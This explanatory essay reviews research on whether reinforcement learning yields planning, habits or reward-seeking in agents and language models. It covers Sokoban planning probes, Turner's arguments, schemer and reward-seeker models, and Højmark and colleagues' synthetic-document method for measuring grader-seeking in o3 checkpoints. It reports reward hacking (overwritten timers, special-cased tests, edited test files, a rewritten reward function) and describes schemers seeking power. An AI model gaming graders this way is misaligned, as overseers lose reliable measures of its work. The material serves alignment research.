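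The *two-step task*, which psychologists use on people, tested planning more directly. In Wang and colleagues' version, action A leads to room 1 with probability 0.75 and to room 2 with probability 0.25, and action B does the reverse. In each episode, one room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has to discover which is which. If room 1 is the better one, A leads to a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and B with probability 0.3.

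Simple model-free and model-based learners can be told apart by what they do after an action leads to the less likely room. Suppose the agent chooses A, ends up in room 2, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner raises its estimate of A's value and repeats A. A model-based learner raises its estimate of room 2's value and switches to B, because B usually leads there.

| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
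|---|---|---|
| Likely room, reward | Repeats the action | Repeats the action |
| Unlikely room, reward | Repeats the action | Switches |
| Likely room, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unlikely room, no reward | Switches | Repeats the action |

The entries give the probability of repeating the last choice. The network showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Its performance fell to chance without the reward input. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) reports the same pattern in eight separately trained networks. It also rules out one model-free explanation by analysing how the previous five trials affected each choice.

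Other explanations are still possible. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that an agent can produce the model-based pattern without planning. Their "reward-as-cue" agent learns a fixed response to each combination of room and outcome, such as "after a reward in room 2, choose B" and "after no reward in room 2, choose A". These responses reproduce the right-hand column of the table. Their "latent-state" agent uses the rewards it has received to estimate which room is currently good, and has a fixed response to that estimate.

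The networks may resemble the latent-state agent. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reports that the activity of such networks works as a belief about which task they are in, and proposes this as an explanation for their model-based behaviour. A fixed response to such a belief would be enough to produce the pattern. One way to check is to reverse the routes occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to room 2. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task with such reversals, after which planning still works but fixed responses do not. Wang and colleagues kept the routes the same throughout their 2016 experiment, so it could not distinguish planning from fixed responses.

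The latent-state agent is still flexible in pursuing reward, because it changes its behaviour when its belief about the reward's location changes. But it is flexible only about things that varied in training. The networks had similar limits. Wang and colleagues trained some of them on pairs of options where one option's chance of reward was always 1 minus the other's. These networks learned to infer each option's value from the other, and then did worse than networks without this training when the two chances were independent.

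### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A box pushed into a corner cannot come out, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm and no built-in search. The network has three layers arranged like the grid and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of levels it had not seen before.

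The researchers then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels the networks solved by about 5%. Extra time can help a network that searches for a solution, but not one that repeats a memorised response.

Performance alone can't show that the network plans, since complicated rules of thumb might also improve with extra computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They guessed that it might represent two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never", if the agent won't do that again.

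To find out, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the answer for a square from a weighted sum of the 32 numbers in a layer of the network at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network itself must have worked out much of the answer. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. On some levels, the network first formed an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

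A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. For each possible answer k, a probe has learned a set of weights w_k. Adding these to the network's activity g at a square,

g′ = g + w_k,

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers added "never" along the short route, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way and solve the level 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% when they used random weights of similar size. Making it push a box the long way worked 80.6% of the time, against 4.1%. In the first layer the result for boxes was much less clear, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

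This is good evidence that the network uses a plan to choose its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) extends the analysis to the individual channels that hold the plan. The network adapted its plans to extra boxes and to walls that appeared during play, but its goal stayed the same. Like the CoinRun agents, it received no reward as input, so if putting boxes on targets had stopped earning points, it would presumably have kept planning how to put them there.

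### Variety, memory and length of training

Training on more varied levels makes agents more capable but does not by itself teach them the intended goal. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned to run right rather than towards the coin, because the coin's position never varied. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues compared networks trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. The extra capacity reduced memorisation, contrary to what one might expect.

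Memory matters for following a reward that moves. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report that a network with frozen weights can still learn, but only if it receives information about recent actions and rewards and can retain it for long enough. Planning a route requires less memory, at least in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence.

Unlike Adams's rats, these agents did not become habitual with longer training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of extra thinking time appears within the first 70 million training steps, then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones. It may have shrunk because familiar puzzles had become routine, or just because the network had become good enough to solve them without the extra time. The rats probably differed because each one pressed the same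 lever for the same food throughout, while the network kept meeting new puzzles that no single routine could solve.

Pressure towards simplicity can push the other way. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent from two recurrent networks, a default policy π₀ and a control policy π that can override it. They trained the agent to maximise

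E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where R is the total reward, L(π₀) measures how complex the default policy is, L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it, and λ sets the weight of both penalties. In a navigation task, a cue told the agent which of two goals to go to, and one goal came up more often than the other. The complete agent went to whichever goal the cue indicated. When the researchers removed the control policy, the default policy ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal. They had built the division into the agent, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. It does show how a cheap habit can form inside an agent that behaves flexibly as a whole.

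None of these experiments varied all the conditions together. Bush and colleagues left for future work the question of what roles network design and environment play in producing planning.

### From game agents to language models

Some of these lessons apply to any kind of network. Knowing that a language model was trained with a model-free algorithm is little help in telling whether it follows routines or plans. A high training score also doesn't show which goal a model learned if several goals would have earned that score. If a coding agent trained only on tasks where passing the tests and writing correct software coincided, it could have learned to aim for either, like the CoinRun agent, and only tasks that separate the two can reveal which. Bush and colleagues see a parallel between their network's revised plans and the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language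 model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

Varying 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but that result can't be used to estimate how many varied tasks a language model would need. CoinRun is also weak evidence that language models will fail to pursue reward. A game agent starts with random weights and no concept of reward or of a grader. The CoinRun agents had no input from which to form one, so "run right" was easier for them to learn than pursuing reward. A language model has already read about tests, scores and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards much more easily than a game agent would.

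The networks on the two-step task had a different advantage, since they received the reward as a number after every action. A language model normally has only its context, so it has to infer what the grader will reward to be flexible in the same way.

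## How training favours routines or reasoning about reward

Researchers disagree about whether training turns a language model's knowledge of reward into a motive or mostly builds routines that happened to earn reward. Much of the debate goes back to an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner.

### What reward does to an agent

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that textbooks often misdescribe trained agents as trying to maximise their reward. The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which are model-free algorithms that adjust the policy directly. In these methods, reward affects the agent only by changing its weights after it has acted, so the agent doesn't have to think about reward.

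The trash-collecting robot that Mallen and Shlegeris mention comes from this essay. A person presses a button each time the robot puts trash in the can, and each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. It has to judge this plan by its existing motives, which are about trash. Pressing the button would only make it more inclined to press the button again, which wouldn't help get the trash put away. If it can foresee that it would end up pressing the button while trash piled up, it has a reason to avoid the button.

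Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that the proofs rely on conditions that no real agent meets, such as trying every action. If people learned under those conditions, they would eventually have to travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce agents that want reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for agents that head for red objects, much as it selected for running right in CoinRun. This argument doesn't settle which of the many motives that fit the training an agent will acquire.

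Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Gradient descent can also strengthen a computation that favoured the rewarded action too weakly to have caused it. A weak tendency to think about the grader could therefore grow even if it had never determined an action.

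### Models that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner thought that an agent that starts out knowing nothing would learn to care about trash long before it understood reward. By the time it could think about reward, its other motives would already control its behaviour. He saw no more reason for it to think about reward early on than to think about the colour of the walls.

Turner (2025) drops this argument in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, because a language model can think about reward from the first episode and training can then strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He also worries that, because models have read many descriptions of clever AIs that crave reward, they may start acting like those AIs once they see themselves as clever AIs.

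Turner still denies that the cheating seen so far amounts to reward optimisation. He distinguishes reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, in which an AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into its code. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an AI that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on a series of increasingly serious exploits, ending with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, Claude rewrote the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

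A reader of the same essay objected, citing an AI that was asked to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like tampering with the measurement itself, but it doesn't show what the AI would choose if it could either finish the task or get the reward, but not both. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AIs, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

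He makes two predictions that experiments could refute. The first is that nobody will publish a credible result in which a system trained by standard reinforcement learning more than 70% of the time chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task, across varied tasks. For the result to count, the system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and its developers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. The second prediction concerns a stronger result, which would also have to show that the behaviour didn't come from stories about AI, for example by reproducing it in a model trained on no text about AI.

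These criteria are demanding. A model could be a strong reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense, following its beliefs about the grader on every task, without tampering with the reward signal. Such a model would be consistent with Turner's predictions, but anyone who expected it to behave the same way without a grader could be badly wrong.

### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* fits Turner's view and its rivals into one framework. It treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that make some actions more likely in some contexts. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the agent's choices would change without it. Some patterns are learned routines, while others are motivations, which favour actions the agent believes will bring about a particular outcome. Patterns gain influence when the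 behaviour they cause leads training to strengthen them.

Mallen and Shlegeris work this out for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The main part of their causal graph runs as follows:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

One can predict how training will treat a motivation by finding its target on the causal graph and asking whether an agent pursuing that target would also increase its own influence. A reward-seeker would, because reward is the only cause of influence in this graph. A schemer wants an outcome that influence helps bring about, such as a world full of paperclips in fifty years, so it also earns reward to gain that influence.

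A *kludge* is an agent with a mixture of drives aimed at things to the left of reward in the graph. It might want tests to pass, including wrong ones, want to please the reward model, and habitually edit the test file in certain situations. If the mixture is just right, the kludge collects as much reward as the reward-seeker and the schemer, and the three can't be distinguished from the training data. They may differ a great deal in deployment. The schemer tries to gain power, while the kludge follows its particular drives in the new setting. The reward-seeker is harder to predict, but Mallen and Shlegeris think it may well act as if it were still in training.

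Some targets lie on a side branch of the graph. Suppose an agent wants a high reward figure to appear in the log files. While it can only do this by passing tests, training strengthens the motive. Once it can edit the log directly, its edits don't change the reward the algorithm uses, so training no longer favours the motive. Whether training favours a motive can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

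The motive that developers want often earns less than the maximum reward. An agent that only wants to write correct code loses points whenever a test is wrong, while an agent that wants tests to pass does not. But training rarely pushes a model to the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them.

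When several motives earn the same reward, other influences determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris group these influences as "implicit priors". Simplicity may favour a single goal that works everywhere over a collection of drives, while speed favours drives that need no reasoning. There are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, though one reader objected that such counting means little without knowing what neural networks learn easily. Disuse works against schemers, because a schemer that never has a reason to turn down reward in training may lose the part of it that would do so and become a reward-seeker.

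One argument against kludges is that they cope badly with novelty. Suppose an agent enters an unfamiliar environment where it has no suitable routine but can work out what would score well. Training then strengthens whatever general motive made it act on that knowledge. Similarly, language models learn general patterns of text more than they memorise particular passages, because a general pattern helps with many texts. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, an agent could manage with one drive for each function.

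The order of events may also matter more than this framework allows. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that tries a hack early in training, gets caught a few times, and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. They concede that if training often works like this, their model will not be very useful for predicting motives.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by Mallen, defines a fitness-seeker as any agent that wants influence in deployment for its own sake or wants an immediate cause of that influence, such as reward. A fitness-seeker might care about reward over a whole episode, or only about the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of discounted rewards from that point on. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, the two are equal, so the agents behave identically.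 A third kind wants to be deployed and will sacrifice reward for it. Redwood Research warns that developers who train away an obvious reward-seeker may get this less noticeable kind instead.

### Why the starting point matters

A tie between motives can also depend on which one was more common to begin with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows why in a simple policy-gradient model. The policy gives each action a a score θ(a), and actions with higher scores are more likely. A training step changes the scores in proportion to

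π(a) × [r(a) − r̄],

where π(a) is the probability of the action, r(a) its reward, and r̄ the average reward across all the agent's actions. If two actions earn the same reward, the bracket is the same for both, so the more common action gets the bigger boost and pulls further ahead. Training in small batches adds luck, because an action that happens to come up in the first few samples can gain a lasting lead.

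Training can temporarily favour a common behaviour over a rarer one that earns more reward. In one of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while a hack always earns 1. Suppose that a model begins with 20% honest attempts, 2% hacks and 78% failures that earn nothing, for an average reward of 0.18. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124 for honest attempts and 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016 for hacks, so training first teaches the model to be honest. If the model reaches 98% honest attempts and 2% hacks, the average reward is 0.804. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so under this formula further training makes them less common and hacks more common.

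If two motives produce the same successful behaviour in training, no amount of training will favour the better one. Geodesic also simulated two such motives that produce opposite behaviour elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves, but did well or badly in the new setting depending on which motive had been more common at the start.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect in a real language model. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B, then fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model chose each character about half the time.

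Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the two sets differed only in their label. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change behaviour by selecting a policy the model already has, including the parts of that policy that never affected its reward. The researchers had put both characters into the model themselves, however, so ordinary models may not contain such neatly separated policies.

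### A race between two kinds of reasoning

Turner noted in 2022 that varied training might favour thinking about reward, because such thoughts could help with both mazes and sonnets while a maze routine helps only with mazes. He added that training would still select just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks themselves. *Physics of RL* turns the idea into equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about the grader and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it relies on local heuristics. Its expected reward in environment i is

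Rᵢ = pᵢsᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)lᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of reward-seeking attempts, sᵢ is their average reward, and lᵢ is the average reward of the rest. The difference sᵢ − lᵢ is the *skill gap*. If it is positive, reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more common.

The essay likens its equations to replicator dynamics, a standard model of competition between types in a population. In replicator dynamics, the logarithm of a type's odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], rises at a rate equal to that type's advantage. Adding *transfer* between environments to this rule gives

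d/dt ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = Σ cᵢⱼ(sⱼ − lⱼ), summed over environments j,

where cᵢⱼ measures how far a tendency to think about reward carries over from environment j to environment i.

Reward-seeking and local heuristics both improve with practice. How fast each improves depends on how often the model uses it and on its *learnability*, or how quickly it responds to practice. This gives local heuristics a big advantage early on. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, local heuristics get 99 times as much practice. The essay assumes that either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so local heuristics can catch up in score before reward-seeking has spread.

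In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local heuristics if it starts at a higher skill level and the heuristics don't improve too fast, or if it starts at the same level and improves much faster. Adding environments has the same effect as increasing learnability, because practice in one environment helps in others. Each new environment may help reward-seeking more than it helps local heuristics, because working out what a grader wants could be useful on almost any graded task, unlike knowing the quirks of one test suite.

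The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more training environments are needed for it to take over. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. The essay finds the same pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and similarity. But these simulations assume that reward-seeking is more skilful on average and transfers no worse than local heuristics. Experiments are needed to test both assumptions.

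The essay acknowledges other simplifications. It sorts every attempt into one of two categories, describes reward-seeking with a single number, adds up transfer from different environments, and trains on all of them at once. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about it. To test the equations, the essay proposes fine-tuning language models so that reward-seeking has a known advantage on some tasks, running reinforcement learning on one task and then on many, and checking whether reward-seeking spreads as predicted. Højmark and colleagues have since measured reward-seeking growing during real training, but growth alone can't show that variety caused it.

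### An illustrative case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of a model's attempts are initially reward-seeking and that these succeed 80% of the time, while local routines succeed 60% of the time. The skill gap is 0.2. Reward-seeking makes up half of all attempts when its log-odds reach zero. They start at ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so if they rise by 0.2 per unit of time, this takes 4.6/0.2, or about 23 units.

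If the local routines improve steadily and catch up after 10 units, the gap averages 0.1 over that period, so the log-odds rise by only 1, to −3.6. Reward-seeking stops rising at about 2.7% of attempts, by which point the model is excellent at the task but rarely reasons about its grader.

Finally, suppose the model trains on many such tasks, and transfer between them makes the push towards reward-seeking six times as strong. The log-odds of reward-seeking then rise by 6, to 1.4, so reward-seeking reaches about 80% before the routines catch up. This could happen, for example, with eleven similar tasks if half of each task's push carried over to each of the others.

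These results depend heavily on the assumption that log-odds rise at the rate of the gap. If training followed the plain gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds, that rate would be multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that seek reward. When p is 1%, this factor is about 0.01, so training would strengthen reward-seeking much more slowly while the model rarely tries it.

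| Skill gap | Log-odds rise at the rate of the gap | Log-odds follow the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | 50% after 23 time units | 50% after about 540 time units |
| Closes over 10 units | Stops at 2.7% | Stops at about 1.01% |
| Closes over 10 units, push six times as strong | Stops at 80% | Stops at about 1.06% |

Under the plain gradient, if reward-seeking started at 1%, the push would have to be about 108 times as strong to bring it to 50% before the gap closed. If it started at 0.1%, the push would have to be about 1,000 times as strong. The required strength rises about tenfold when the starting rate falls tenfold, which would give a straight line on a graph like the one in *Physics of RL*. Under the faster rule, the same drop in starting rate raises the required multiple only from 4.6 to 6.9.

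Variety in training may therefore matter less than how often a model thinks about reward to begin with. This makes Turner's concession about pretraining more important. A model that already considers what the grader will reward in a tenth of its attempts needs much less help from varied training than a model that does so in one attempt in a thousand.

### Slow reasoning and borrowed skill

*Physics of RL* sets aside training that penalises long reasoning. If reasoning about the grader in the example lowers reward by 0.15 because it makes answers longer, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. Reward-seeking then takes about 92 units of time to reach half of all attempts, even if the routines never improve. If the penalty is above 0.2, training makes reward-seeking rarer.

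An agent that wants reward, however, doesn't have to reason about it every time. It could rely on fast habits for familiar tasks and think about the grader only in unusual cases. Redwood Research's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* models how higher-level goals, explicit reasoning and learned heuristics might work together in this way. Such an agent's reasoning would put it at little disadvantage in training. But it would need to recognise when to override a habit, because an agent that never did would behave just like a kludge.

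Training efficiency can also favour reward-seeking. One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested that if a single general skill could replace hundreds of local ones, training should arrive at it however rare it was at first, because learning all the local skills takes a lot of training. The same commenter thought that reward-seeking shouldn't develop if it only works by relying on local skills. For example, a model must be able to program before it helps to know that a grader rewards working code, and by then it may not need to think about the grader.

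The essay mentions this dependence in a footnote and draws the opposite conclusion. If local skill also improves reward-seeking attempts, but reward-seeking doesn't improve local skill, reward-seeking should spread more easily. In the illustrative case, if knowing what the grader wants always adds 0.2 to the success rate, reward-seeking attempts improve from 0.8 to 1 as the routines improve from 0.6 to 0.8. The gap stays at 0.2 throughout, so the extra practice that routines get no longer helps them catch up.

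Whether dependence on local skill helps or hurts reward-seeking thus comes down to whether knowledge of the grader still increases reward once the model is good at the task. On a coding task where every test is correct, it may not. If some tests are wrong, knowing that only the test results count can help a model pass tests that correct code would fail. This advantage disappears if the wrong tests follow a recognisable pattern, because the model can then learn a routine for them too. It lasts longest when the flaws in the grading keep changing, because a routine learned for one flaw doesn't work on the next.

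## Measuring reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader wants

To test whether reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward more, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and checked whether their behaviour changed to match. Theory can't settle the question, and neither can observing models on tasks where the same behaviour satisfies both the user and the grader. The researchers studied *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different moments in its training, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve task performance, and the checkpoints had received no safety training.

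Reading what models write while they reason is simpler, but it can miss reward-seeking. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but a model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. And when long reasoning mentions graders, users and many other things, it is often unclear which of them led to the action.

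### Stating the belief in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to tell it something different in the prompt. Researchers could tell the model in one prompt that the grader rewards double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, and in another the reverse. Comparing the answers would then show whether the model follows the grader or the users. However, the claims are false and rather odd, so a model may not believe them. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the testers want, which is itself a way of pleasing a grader.

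The researchers also tried this version. Models with explicit orders to please one party gave answers that followed that party. The ordinary o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader wherever the conflict appeared in the prompt, so the test could detect reward-seeking. But it did not rank the early and late checkpoints consistently. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap between grader and users was 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 69 at the late one, while the gap between grader and OpenAI's leadership went from 50 to 48. When the conflict was in the higher-priority system or developer messages, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

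GPT-5.5, a later model, was even less stable. In one set of prompts, its gaps in favour of the grader were 19 and 40 points, but they fell to −9 and −5 when the researchers added a line naming the task "subtle_bug".

Højmark and colleagues mainly blame *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming increased between the two checkpoints. The late checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions less reliably, which would shrink its gaps in any test that relies on the prompt. But part of their argument is circular, because they fault the prompt test for not showing the rise in reward-seeking they expected, when the test was supposed to find out whether there was one. The GPT-5.5 result is a better reason to distrust the test, since a measure of a lasting disposition shouldn't change sign because of one irrelevant line.

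### Instilling the belief through finetuning

*Synthetic document finetuning* trains the belief into the model's weights instead. The researchers write a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model extracts individual facts from it and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, totaling roughly 10 million tokens. The model under study then trains on these documents by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining. The coding prompts it later receives don't mention what the grader prefers.

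One document is a video script in which an engineer reviews a colleague's code. He says that OpenAI's graders prefer *list comprehensions*, a one-line way of building a list in Python, to the longer *for-loop*, and that solutions using list comprehensions consistently pass 96% of quality checks. In another document, a transcript of a company meeting, an executive says that Sam Altman has made double quotation marks compulsory.

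The documents describe what the grader or the leadership wants but not how AI models respond to it, because a model could simply copy behaviour it had read about. Anthropic has run an experiment with documents that do describe an AI model's behaviour, finetuning models on text about a fictional Claude driven to maximise reward. A model that hacks after such training may just be imitating the fictional Claude.

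Researchers using this technique often add a marker to each document and mix in ordinary text to stop the model from bringing up its new facts in unrelated conversations. Højmark and colleagues dropped both precautions. In early trials their models could recite the facts when asked but often failed to use them on coding tasks.

### Belief transfer and the grader gap

A model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that graders reward them may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too, and be writing them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility *belief transfer*, and they encountered it early on. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional European regulation in favour of comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would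 want to comply with the regulation, and wrote comprehensions. Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents were about, so the shift could not be used to tell whom a model was trying to please.

Their solution is to finetune two copies of the model on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learns that the grader G prefers style f and that another authority D, such as users, prefers the alternative, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers in style f, the *grader gap* is

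R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If a model writes comprehensions 90% of the time out of habit, both copies do so and the gap is zero. A model that serves users has a negative gap. The subtraction also removes any general effect of reading thousands of documents about comprehensions and loops, because both copies read a similar amount about each. A gap of zero is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model could be ignoring both authorities or weighing them equally.

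Percentages understate changes near the ends of the scale. If a model already uses double quotes 97% of the time, a new belief can add 3 points at most. The main results therefore use log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f), where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]

The researchers add one imaginary answer in each style before computing R, so that R stays finite when all or none of the answers are in style f.

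### Models with known aims

The researchers first tried their method on models whose aims they knew, to check that it didn't favour the grader regardless of the model. They made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that aimed to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they told the model to act for one of these authorities in tasks where all three wanted different things, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the reasoning in those attempts rewritten so that pleasing this authority read as the model's own goal, and finetuned the model on the result.

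On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap on comprehensions favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three further coding evaluations, the gaps again favoured the right authority for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions. The user-pleasing version partly failed, because its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users on all three.

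Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than their method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and tended to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing version also learned its role less well than the other two versions. When asked directly whom it optimised for, it named users on 82% of questions, while the others named their authorities on 99% and 94%. Even so, its gap moved towards users on all four evaluations compared with the original model.

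The explanation is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would have produced the same pattern. The original Kimi K2.5 had gaps close to zero on comprehensions, which is some evidence against a strong bias. Changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than the documents about users, this affects two versions of a model similarly and mostly cancels when one compares them.

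The two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research allow a fairer comparison of this kind, because the people who designed the measurement did not help train them. On short Python tasks, the gap for comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three rivals, was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the reward hacker. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes reward hackers made from the same two base models, and they are probably the ones measured here.

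The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned. A narrow habit of editing test files would not make a model's behavior depend on whether graders like comprehensions, so the training must have taught something broader. The hacking also persisted after the finetuning, though in a different form. The gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model did. But 39% of the time it passed a test that no legitimate solution could pass, compared with 16% for the original, typically by writing a special case into its solution.

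### Four checkpoints of o3

For the o3 run, the researchers took four evenly spaced checkpoints. They set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, fictional European law. Each of the six pairs disagreed about three style questions: whether to use comprehensions or loops, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether code should catch errors or stop on them. With two opposite copies for each combination of pair and style question, that makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 finetuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total.

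The researchers tested every model on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these set the coding task in a morally loaded situation, such as one where the model could falsify a compliance report or switch off a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. Averaged over all 14, the gap between the grader and each of its rivals grew from the early to the late checkpoint, and the posterior probability of this growth rounds to 1.000 for each rival. The three pairs without the grader changed much less, though users probably gained on European law (probability 0.98).

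The average conceals weaker results on two of the original evaluations:

| Probability that the gap grew | Grader vs users | Grader vs leadership | Grader vs European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The 0.17 suggests that the gap between grader and users shrank on the ethical dilemmas. The last row matters more because its exercises, in which the model uses tools in a coding environment, are the closest of the four to everyday programming. The researchers added the ten morally loaded tasks because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average over 14 evaluations may therefore overstate how much reward-seeking grew on routine work.

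These probabilities also cover only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of answers, not the variation between finetuning runs, because each combination had only one run. When the researchers repeated one such run five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other, which is reassuring, although any two runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents. A larger uncertainty is that all four checkpoints come from one reinforcement-learning run. The synthetic documents are public, so others can repeat the work on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but not on o3 without access to the checkpoints.

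### Breaking a promise

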